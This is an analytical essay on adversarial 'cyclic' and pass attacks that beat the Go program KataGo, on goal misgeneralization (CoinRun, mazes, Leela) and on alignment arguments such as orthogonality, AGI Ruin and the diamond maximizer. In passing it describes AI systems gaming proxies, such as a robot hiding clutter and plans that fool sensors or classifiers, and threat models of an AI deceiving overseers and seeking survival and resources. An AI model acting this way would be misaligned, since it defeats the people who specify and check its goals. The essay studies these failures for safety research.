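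More examples help only if the network can generalize from them. In a 2024 comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the three defences, Wu listed some of the ways fights over rings differ. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small one or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and may contain another ring. Each group can have a different number of liberties. These features combine into an enormous number of cases, as they do in ordinary fights over groups. Self-play explores ordinary fights thoroughly, but too little of what the network learns from them seems to transfer to rings.

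This would explain why the repairs work against known attacks and then fail against new ones. An adversary needs only one kind of ring that the network misjudges, and once it finds one that wins, its training gives it no incentive to search for others. Retraining KataGo on that attack fixes similar cases but leaves many others. Starting self-play games from positions with rings is also limited, because KataGo still plays both sides and mostly tests the continuations that its own network rates as promising.

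A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted another kind of failure, in which the network would learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this when the attack moved to another, and go round in circles. The nine rounds of training don't fit that prediction well. The last defender still beat all eight earlier adversaries, so it had kept its old defences. Its trouble was with versions it hadn't met. (The researchers note that its training data still included games from every earlier round, which would have helped to prevent forgetting.)

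Wu had encountered a similar weakness before anyone trained an adversary. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, he describes a famous Go problem that all modern programs failed, although self-play had made them extremely good at ordinary games. He trained KataGo for a week on that problem alone. This is practical for one known position, but covering rings the same way would require first finding all the important kinds of ring.

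In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computation. They also suggest training the program against a population of varied opponents instead of a single copy of itself, or letting it keep learning while an opponent tries to exploit it. They didn't test any of these proposals.

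### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. According to its training site, volunteers were still generating self-play games in 2025 and 2026, and the current run has passed 106 million training games. In March and April 2026, the project added two strong networks from outside contributors. On 29 July it released the first official version that can run transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. It uploaded the first transformers to the main training run in late August and prepared to use them for self-play. On 15 September it reported that training looked fast and healthy, although problems in the training process were probably limiting the new networks' strength. The site now lists a transformer as its strongest reliably rated network.

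None of the site's updates from these two years mentions cyclic groups, and there appears to be no published test of the new networks against a freshly trained adversary. The most recent such test was on the May 2024 network, which lost 56% of its games. The new networks have had more training, and their design may help somewhat. But the earlier transformer also lost rings, and no repair has yet held against an adversary trained to get around it. Unless someone shows otherwise, it is reasonable to assume that the current KataGo can still be beaten this way, though nobody has measured how hard that would be.

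KataGo's published ratings can't show whether retraining has cured the weakness, because they come from games between KataGo networks. Two networks that both overestimate the safety of large rings would be unlikely to attack each other's rings.

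## Are these failures of aim or failures of skill?

KataGo can learn to defend the kinds of stone ring it trains on and still lose a slightly different one. Training might have given it the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization), or the right goal but too little skill to reach it (a capability failure). Researchers have produced fairly clear cases of goal misgeneralization in much simpler games, which provide a comparison for KataGo.

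### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

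The reward was correct throughout, but in training, running to the end earned exactly as much as going for the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

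Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A chess program would behave similarly if it kept capturing pieces when it could already force mate. Leela's users complain that it does nearly the opposite and gives pieces away in won endgames.

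*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains why a correct reward isn't enough. Training scores a network only on the situations it meets there. If two possible networks do equally well in those situations but behave differently elsewhere, their scores don't distinguish them, and which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance.

In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and collecting penalties, even though its inputs included them. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent navigated well towards the wrong thing. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure.

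### What newer experiments add

Low reward in a new situation is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because an agent that wanders aimlessly also gets low reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures how much reward an agent would have earned if a proxy goal had been its real objective. In the paper's mazes, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the failing agents scored low on reaching it and high on reaching the corner.

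They also work out how such an agent can survive training. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels are ones where pursuing the proxy costs reward. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

$$\text{average shortfall} \le (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha\times 1 = \alpha$$

Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average may produce this agent if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. If one level in a thousand is like this, the wrong goal lowers the average by at most 0.001. Rare rings barely affect KataGo's training loss for much the same reason, so rarity can explain a missing skill as easily as a wrong goal.

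Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested standard training in three environments. In two of them, agents learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. In the third, 1% was enough. They then tried training on levels that an adversary chose for their high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one. They prove that an idealized version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In practice it usually helped, but in a maze with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible return badly.

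KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence resembled training on high-regret positions, since the adversary looked for positions where KataGo did badly. But high regret can come from a wrong goal or from poor play, and this kind of training counters both. Its partial success with KataGo therefore doesn't show which of them caused the losses.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents have stable preferences at all outside their training. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and most of these agents then trained on a second object. Each agent then faced 276 pairings of objects, many of them new to it. The researchers gave every object $A$ a score $s_A$ for each agent and assumed that

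$$\Pr(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If an agent picks a red cross over a blue ring 73% of the time, and the ring over a black diamond 73% of the time, this formula implies it should pick the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. In 89.7% of the pairings that the researchers left out when fitting the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

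The training did not require such consistency. The agents mostly chose by shape rather than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. So a learned preference can be definite enough to measure in situations the agent never trained on, at least in small mazes. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on KataGo or Leela.

### Three tests

These experiments suggest three tests for a program that fails at its intended goal.

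The belief test asks whether the program wrongly rates itself as winning. If it does, its moves may be reasonable attempts to win, given a false estimate. (A "belief" here is just the value head's prediction.)

The information test is whether better information moves the program towards the win. The agent that followed the wrong partner clearly failed this test, because it received the penalties as input and kept following that partner.

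The rival-end test is whether the program competently pursues some other end that one can name. Shah and colleagues make a strict version of this a requirement for goal misgeneralization. The program's behaviour in the new situation must be close to optimal for some non-trivial task.

The table applies the tests to the attacks on KataGo and to Leela's forgotten puzzles, with the CoinRun agent for comparison.

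| Case | Does it wrongly rate itself as winning? | Does better information move it towards the win? | Does it competently pursue another end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Yes, it predicts a reward at the end wall even without the coin | No, it runs past the coin | Yes, the right-hand end of the level |
| Pass attack | Yes | Yes, a short search stops it | Not the whole program; the network alone might be playing for a win under human scoring |
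| Gift attack | It misjudges the gift; its rating of the whole position is less clear | Unclear, since the attack works even against superhuman search | None found |
| Cyclic attack | Yes, usually until just before the capture | Partly, since deeper search and retraining both reduce its losses | None found |
| Forgotten puzzles | Usually not, since the value head ranks the winning move higher | Yes, search recovers nearly all of them | Possibly, safe-looking play |

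The belief test is the least useful of the three, because it gives the same result for the CoinRun agent as for KataGo. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which predicts future reward much as a value head predicts the result of a game. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. The agent also ran past coins elsewhere in the level, which counts against the interpretation that it wanted the coin and wrongly expected to find it at the wall.

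The formal definitions don't settle KataGo's case either. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a sequence of moves $\tau$ would be for an agent pursuing some reward $R$ and for a "device" $d$, which follows a fixed pattern of behaviour without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight of each reward or device. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns little true reward and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is the larger of the two probabilities. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a program that reliably went to the wrong square, and 6.7% to one that got stuck.

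KataGo's games are far too large for this calculation, but if someone could do it, the ring losses would probably meet the formal definition, because nearly all of KataGo's moves are strong and it loses. They could meet it even though the reward that best explains KataGo's moves may well be winning, because the sum over $R$ includes the true reward. The informal definition in the same paper avoids this problem, since it requires the agent to appear to optimize a different reward.

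Shah and colleagues also require the program to be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would teach it to do the task well. KataGo arguably meets this requirement for the rings in any one attack, since it learned to defend those fairly quickly, but not for rings in general. If it meets the requirement, its losses are not a capability failure by this definition, and without a rival goal they are not goal misgeneralization either.

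### Reading the losses as false estimates

The best evidence that KataGo has the right aim is that it makes fewer of these mistakes when it searches more. A short search is enough to stop it from passing too early, and it loses fewer ring-shaped groups of stones as its search gets deeper. If it were pursuing something other than winning, more search should make it better at getting that other thing, and there would be no particular reason for it to win more often.

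The correction seems to come from different places in the two attacks. In the pass attack, the search reaches the end of the game and the coded rules return a loss. Rings are usually captured well before the end, so there the correction presumably comes from the value head, which rates KataGo as losing once the ring is gone. The value head therefore seems to estimate the chance of winning both before and after the capture, but to do it badly in the positions leading up to it. The CoinRun critic, by contrast, still predicted a high reward at the wall when the coin wasn't there.

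KataGo also gains nothing by losing its ring, whereas the CoinRun agent that missed the coin still reached the end of the level. KataGo loses stones, territory and usually the game along with the ring, so all the obvious proxies for winning in Go would have favored saving it. An odder proxy is still possible, but nobody has named one that predicts these moves better than the explanation that KataGo is trying to win and misjudges the ring as safe.

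Retraining results point the same way. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and 10% was about enough in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. During the nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo played a larger share of its games than that against the adversary, yet a new version of the attack still usually worked. The shares aren't strictly comparable across such different games. But an agent that already knows how to reach a coin needs only a few examples to learn that the coin is the goal. KataGo had thousands of examples showing that losing the ring loses the game, but it still lacked the skill to tell in general which rings were in danger.

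Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar failure in programs that plan by generating possible situations and steering towards them. Most of these programs accepted the situations they generated without checking them, including ones they could never reach, and Zhao calls the resulting behaviour delusional. Adding a separate component that learned to reject infeasible targets improved performance considerably. This component changes the planner's estimate of what it can achieve without changing its reward.

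### Reading the losses as a wrong aim

Someone could accept all this and still say that KataGo has the wrong aim, because far from the end of a game its search steers by the value head's predictions. Let $w(s)$ be the true value of a position and $e(s)$ the value head's error. The prediction is then

$$v(s) = w(s) + e(s)$$

Suppose position A has a true value of 0.2, which the value head estimates correctly. Position B is lost, with a true value of −1, but the value head's error there is +1.9, so it estimates 0.9 and the program plays toward B. We can describe the program as aiming for $w$ and being mistaken about B, or as aiming for $w + e$ and achieving it. Both descriptions predict the same move.

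Failures of aim and failures of skill are hard to tell apart because of what a value head computes. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. A value head combines the two in a single number, the reward the program can expect given how the game works, so a wrong number doesn't show which of the two the network got wrong.

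The way the search uses the number, though, suggests that the program treats its first rating of B as a provisional estimate of what comes later. Suppose the next visit below B reaches a position that the value head correctly rates at −1. The average for B falls to (0.9 − 1)/2 = −0.05, and A now looks better (leaving aside the bonus for moves with few visits). Later ratings soon outweigh the first one. If the program valued reaching B for its own sake, low ratings for the positions after B wouldn't cancel what it had gained by getting there.

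So "mistaken about who is winning" is the better description of KataGo as a whole program. This argument doesn't apply to the network without search, because nothing revises its first estimate before it moves.

### Two heads that disagree

Forgotten puzzles are harder to classify, because Leela's value head usually favours the winning move while its policy head prefers a safer-looking one.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar split between policy and critic in CoinRun when they let the agent run through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's predicted reward was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Leela's value head is usually right about the moves,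 so only its policy head seems to have learned a proxy.

Sandmann and colleagues argue that the policy head's caution is sensible in training but carries over to positions where it throws away a win. This supports calling the failure a wrong aim, and it resembles an agent running right when the coin is on the left. The steering experiments also suggest that this caution affects which move the network plays.

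One reason to hesitate before calling these failures of aim is that the network doesn't identify a win and then reject it. The value head's better ratings come from separate runs on the position after each move. An intermediate layer often favours the right move, but it can do so without representing that the move wins.

The other test is the rival-end test. If the network were competently pursuing safety, its moves would have to make it safe. In the mate-in-two puzzle described earlier, the quiet queen move it preferred left it in a losing position, so the move failed even as safe play. That is a single example, and nobody has checked how often the network's choices in forgotten puzzles are safe. If it regularly passed up wins for secure positions, the case for a second aim would be much stronger. For now, a bias towards moves that look a certain way fits the evidence better than a goal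 of staying safe.

Search corrects nearly all these mistakes, so only the policy head could have the wrong aim. That head was trained only to predict the search's choices, and judged by that objective, its mistakes are poor predictions, which are failures of skill.

### Is there a goal inside the program to get wrong?

The question of aim or skill assumes that a program has a goal and a set of beliefs, and that one can be wrong while the other is right. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, challenge this assumption. Their essay disputes a common argument that AI systems will probably develop hidden aims. Part of it attacks what they call goal realism, the view that goals are real parts of a system and explain its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, on which a system learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and people may then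 describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. (Belrose later called this part "an argument in the alternative", meaning that the essay's main conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

They argue that we may learn little about what a system does even from finding an explicit objective inside it. A hospital planner might, for example, ask a language model for several surgical plans, have a classifier estimate the odds that each one leads to a malpractice suit, and pick the plan with the lowest odds. What it does depends on both the plans the language model suggests and how the classifier scores them. If the planner considers vastly more plans, it will tend to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

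This is quite close to how Leela and KataGo combine their policy and value heads, but the hospital planner has no way to check its scores, so considering more plans makes it worse. KataGo's search checks its scores against later positions and sometimes against the rules, and KataGo loses less often when it searches more.

Goal realists have a good reply here, because each of these programs has code that scores a finished game, and that code looks very much like a goal. If someone reversed it so that checkmate counted as a loss for the player who gave it, AlphaZero would start avoiding checkmates as soon as its search found them, without any retraining. Its opening play would stay much the same, because its value head would still predict results under the old rule. The coded goal is real, but it controls play only when the search reaches finished games. Belrose and Pope's argument that training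 is unlikely to produce a separate goal component applies to the network, where nobody has found one, but not to the scoring code, which programmers wrote.

A more general objection is that goals could be physical parts of a system without being separate from everything else. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called doing away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism". Someone who thinks everything reduces to physics can still reduce a goal to a mechanism inside the system instead of to the system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope concede in a footnote that this possibility keeps their argument from being airtight. They reply that a system's goal can't change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation, and that a difference that never showed up in behaviour would have no practical consequences.

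That answer lets even a reductionist distinguish aim from skill. A program that plays to win but misjudges rings will defend its ring once it has searched far enough, while a program that is indifferent to losing rings won't. Anyone can observe this difference without deciding whether goals are real parts of a program. The network alone provides much less evidence because it can't search further. The only way to see what would correct it is to train it more, and that changes the network whose goal was in question.

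## What do these programs show about giving a machine a simple goal?

AlphaZero's programmers could produce a program that plays to lose by reversing the sign of the game result in its code and training it again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a machine of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

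Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths and act on them. He replies that the machine's other desires might override these truths, or that it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

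The game programs give the thesis limited support. One training method produced programs that learned to win three different games, and Pasqualini and colleagues changed a Go program's training target so that it played for points instead of wins. But none of these programs can consider whether its goal is worth having, so they don't test the objection about moral truths.

### A machine that could exist and one that people can build

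The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply people could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to build one.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a stronger version, in which a machine that pursues a goal needs no complications beyond what it needs to work out how to achieve that goal. This is still a claim about the finished machine, so it could be true even if no known training method would produce one.

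*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who defend the claim that a machine's intelligence and motivations could be unrelated, then rely on the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them. The post argues that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. AlphaZero plays to win, but programmers wrote the win condition into its search, and training had to produce only the network. Concluding from its play that training can reliably give a machine a simple goal would be a similar mistake in the optimistic direction.

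### Is a goal that is easy to write also easy to instil?

Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. Programmers can train a chess program on checkmate itself. But nobody can write down everything that people value, so programmers who want a machine to serve human values have to train it on a stand-in, and it may learn to exploit the difference between the stand-in and those values.

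This argument covers only part of the problem. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction from AI, separates two tasks. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal for training, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue it. An exact rule solves outer alignment if the rule is what people want, but inner alignment still has to be solved.

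If training tends to find simple solutions, a network might learn a short goal more readily than a complicated substitute. MIRI expects the same tendency to leave the system with proxies for the goal, because training would find the simplest thing that works well enough and then build on it. AlphaZero's development is partly consistent with this, since its value head relied on material before it took account of king safety. But those early proxies gave way to better estimates as training continued.

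A rule that is short in code can also be hard for a network to learn. In Nim, a one-line formula determines who is winning, yet the small network that Zhou and Riis trained on seven heaps did no better than chance. In chess, it takes little code to recognize checkmate but a large network to judge who will win when thirty pieces are still on the board. The program depends on that judgement when its search can't reach the end of the game, and an exact win condition doesn't make the judgement any simpler.

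### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a much stronger objection in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 essay on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argued that training hard on an exact, simple objective doesn't create a system that represents the objective internally and keeps pursuing it in new situations.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how successfully an organism and its relatives pass on their genes, but humans don't explicitly pursue it. They want things that used to accompany it, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. He expects machine training to have a similar result, because the first high-scoring solutions it finds won't aim at the score. He also says there is no general method for putting a particular goal inside a network or checking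 that it is there, since training acts only on outputs.

He also explains why a system's goals might go wrong when its skills don't. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to match the objective throughout training. He concludes in *AGI Ruin* that once a system's capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than its alignment.

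Evolution is only loosely comparable to training a network. Natural selection acts on genomes, and each person's brain then learns from its own rewards, such as the taste of food, whereas training directly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss. In *The Problem*, MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the two are alike in the ways that matter here.

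The CoinRun agent is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because it learned the wrong goal from an exact, simple reward. But the same reward worked much better once a few training levels had the coin away from the wall.

KataGo fits Yudkowsky's argument less well. Its losses seem to come more from a lack of skill than from a wrong goal, so here capability failed to generalize. Self-play also failed to correct KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his claim is about systems whose abilities generalize far beyond their training, and KataGo's do not.

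More recently, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) challenged the idea that training produces a system that meets the specified objective, even approximately, in every situation. It calls this idea the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and gives three kinds of error that prevent it from holding exactly. A network may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error), its training data may cover too little (estimation error), or training may not find the best parameters (optimization error). The paper concludes that we can't robustly implement an intended goal in an AI system. KataGo's trouble with rings seems to be mainly estimation error, since rings are rare in self-play. But an imperfect solution doesn't necessarily have a different goal, so these errors alone don't establish Yudkowsky's claim.

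Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that training can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those it trained on, but doubt that the friendliness would last once the AI had invented new technology and created new options for itself.

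### A machine that makes diamonds

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a problem that removes the complexity of human values altogether. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a description of a program that, run on an impossibly large but finite computer, would make about as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because it has an exact definition. A carbon atom counts if it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the score is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in that state:

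$$U = \sum_i \int b_i(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 while carbon atom $i$ is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the time a clock travelling with the atom would measure.

The diamond goal is nearly as exact as checkmate, but nobody knows how to write a program that would achieve it, even with unlimited computing power. With that much power, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end.

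One difficulty is that the machine is part of the world it acts on. It might fail to predict that an anvil falling on its hardware would stop it, which *Diamond maximizer* calls the anvil problem. It might also build other machines or change itself, and the goal has to carry over when it does. A chess program doesn't face these problems because its hardware isn't on the board.

Yudkowsky describes an easier version of the problem, in which the machine runs outside the world and doesn't have to reason about itself. The main problem left is ontology identification, which means finding what the goal refers to in the machine's own model of the world. If the machine's best theory of physics describes only fields and contains no separate objects called atoms, someone has to specify which patterns in the fields count as carbon atoms, perhaps for a theory no human has seen. *Ontology identification*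 works through attempts to write such a goal by hand and the difficulties they run into. In chess, the programmers decide how the program represents a king, so the rule code can always find one.

Turner, who had argued that trained systems don't seek reward, offered a more optimistic approach in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. He described a scenario he considered plausible, in which relatively simple techniques produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds without having to maximize their number. In a later exchange, *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he argued that an AI whose decisions already depended mostly on diamonds would tend to keep that goal, because adopting another one would lead to fewer diamonds. He acknowledged that this could go wrong, and said he hadn't claimed to solve the maximization problem.

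Soares thinks proposals for training an AI to care somewhat about diamonds miss the purpose of the diamond problem. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making*, he describes the problem as a way to draw attention to the challenge of organizing a mind around something like a "goal slot", where its builders could put any goal they chose.

The two sides want different things. The code that scores AlphaZero's finished games is a goal slot of a sort, but the program's value head has nothing similar. KataGo is closer to what Turner hopes for, since it wins nearly all its ordinary games without playing every position well. That level of reliability would satisfy someone who wanted a lot of diamonds, but not someone who needed to know what a machine would do in every situation.

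### What the games provided

Board games gave these programs several advantages that a diamond-making machine would mostly lack.

AlphaZero has a perfect simulator. In chess, it may misjudge who is winning after a sequence of 100 moves, but its code computes exactly where the pieces would be. A machine making diamonds would have to predict the effects of its actions with a learned model of physics, engineering and people. If its prediction for each step of a plan were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, a 100-step plan would go entirely as predicted only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

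Code can also check the result of a game, though in Go the rule it checks isn't quite the one people use, which is why Go players disputed the pass attack. A machine meant to make diamonds would have to check its results with sensors, and it could satisfy the sensors without making diamonds. Suppose one plan in a million makes real diamonds and one in a thousand makes something else that satisfies the sensors. A search that took the first plan to satisfy them would choose a fake about 99.9% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that minimizes visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

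Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that no reward computed from sensor data is safe for a sufficiently capable system to maximize, because the system could deceive or replace the people who issue the reward. He also says nobody knows how to use current methods to point a system at things in the world instead of at its inputs. An exact definition of diamond doesn't solve either problem, because nobody can give the machine the definition's true value.

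A game-playing program can also check the real outcome of a line of play while it is choosing its move. This advantage is the easiest to study, because researchers can remove it by turning off the search. The pass attack beat KataGo almost every time when KataGo played without search, and stopped working once KataGo searched enough. Search also removed nearly all of the strong Leela network's endgame mistakes, although some of that improvement came from the value head's estimates of later positions, not only from reaching finished games. A machine making diamonds can't check the real outcome of a plan before carrying it out. It would have to choose by estimates alone, as KataGo does when it misjudges a ring of stones whose capture lies too far ahead for its search to reach.

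The game-playing programs could practise almost without limit, and losing did no harm. According to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, people will have to align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first critical try, because a failure could kill everyone. They would have to train it in safe conditions, and its good behaviour would then have to carry over to dangerous ones. KataGo's history gives some reason to worry about this, because each repair came after someone had found a new way to beat it, and none prevented the next attack. But Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the first serious failure being irreversible. If a diamond-making machine failed in a laboratory, engineers could repair it, much as Wu retrained KataGo.

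Finally, these programs have very few possible actions. On each turn KataGo can place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass. It can't gain by interfering with the scoring code, the opponent or its own hardware. A machine acting in the world might be able to interfere with such things, and its goal could give it reasons to. *Instrumental Convergence*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence with an open-ended goal would want to survive and acquire more resources. Making diamonds is open-ended, because more carbon always allows a higher score, whereas a chess program can't get a better result than a win.

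### High average performance and success everywhere

With these advantages, an exact reward was enough to produce play that was superhuman on average. AlphaZero is the clearest case, because it learned only from results and its own search. Dharna and colleagues also describe learning systems that reached superhuman play in other games, and they collect cases where learning went wrong because the reward or the constraints left something out. They still expect the same methods to help with scientific discovery if people supply the kind of well-scoped objectives and rigorous verification that the games had from the start.

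An exact reward may not be enough for success everywhere. KataGo had all five advantages and still lost most of its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat. The margin term in its reward can't explain the losses, since saving the rings would also have improved the margin. The losses don't settle whether the reward gave the program the right aim everywhere, because a program can aim to win and still misjudge how to do it.

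How much this gap matters depends on what people want from a machine. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says people should aim for AI that follows instructions safely. He thinks this leaves much more room for error than building an AI that pursues exactly the right long-term goal, because the motivations that matter most are the ones that make the AI reject opportunities to go rogue.

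KataGo's play suggests that this tolerance depends on how often the errors come up. They hardly matter in ordinary games, where opponents seldom attack large rings, but they are disastrous against an opponent that looks for them. Similarly, an AI that usually rejected harmful options could be safe enough in ordinary use and still fail if an attacker, or its own search for good plans, kept finding the exceptions.

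### Are games too unlike general agents?

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong post, argues that games can't support conclusions about goals in the wider world. "Trying to win" describes a chess program only if we consider nothing but legal moves. A program with the goal of winning by legal moves and ignoring everything else would choose the same moves on the board as one with the goal of winning by any means, including cutting off the opponent's power. Nothing in the training would favour the second goal.

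Some of the post's other evidence is weaker. It points out that a chess program doesn't look for more games to win, but the win condition covers only a single game, so it gives no reason to play another. The post also notes that the program gets no reward after training. A trained network can keep the tendencies it learned without further reward, so the lack of reward doesn't show that it has no goal.

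A MIRI staff member replied in the comments that chess systems are safe because they have so few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. The staff member argued that people could list all the outputs in advance and check that none is dangerous, which is impossible for a general system. The post's author answered that how narrow the training is matters more than the number of outputs, and predicted that a language model trained to play chess could become very good at it without acquiring any desire to win outside the game.

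MIRI's use of chess doesn't depend on settling this. *The Problem* cites Stockfish as a system that relentlessly pursues a goal and changes its plans when an opponent gets in the way. Programmers wrote Stockfish's search and its rule for checkmate, so the example illustrates goal pursuit but doesn't show that training can instil a goal. The staff member likewise called the chess examples "just existence proofs" that machines can do such things. *AGI Ruin* mentions AlphaZero only to show that a machine can quickly surpass human knowledge without learning from human games.

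The differences also limit what we can learn from KataGo's losses. KataGo's network doesn't learn during a game, so it can lose to the same trick repeatedly. It can't read a warning about rings or ask for help. A general agent might do both, and might understand its task much more richly. Another commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* similarly argues that AlphaGo models only the board and possible moves, while language models train on enough text to develop complex ideas about the world.

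This is a good reason not to estimate how often general agents will fail from how often KataGo loses its ring-shaped groups. But the claim that an exact reward always produces success everywhere is still false, because KataGo is a counterexample, even with unusually favourable training. AlphaZero's success is harder to extend to general agents, because much of it depended on a perfect simulator and a result that code can check, which other machines may lack.
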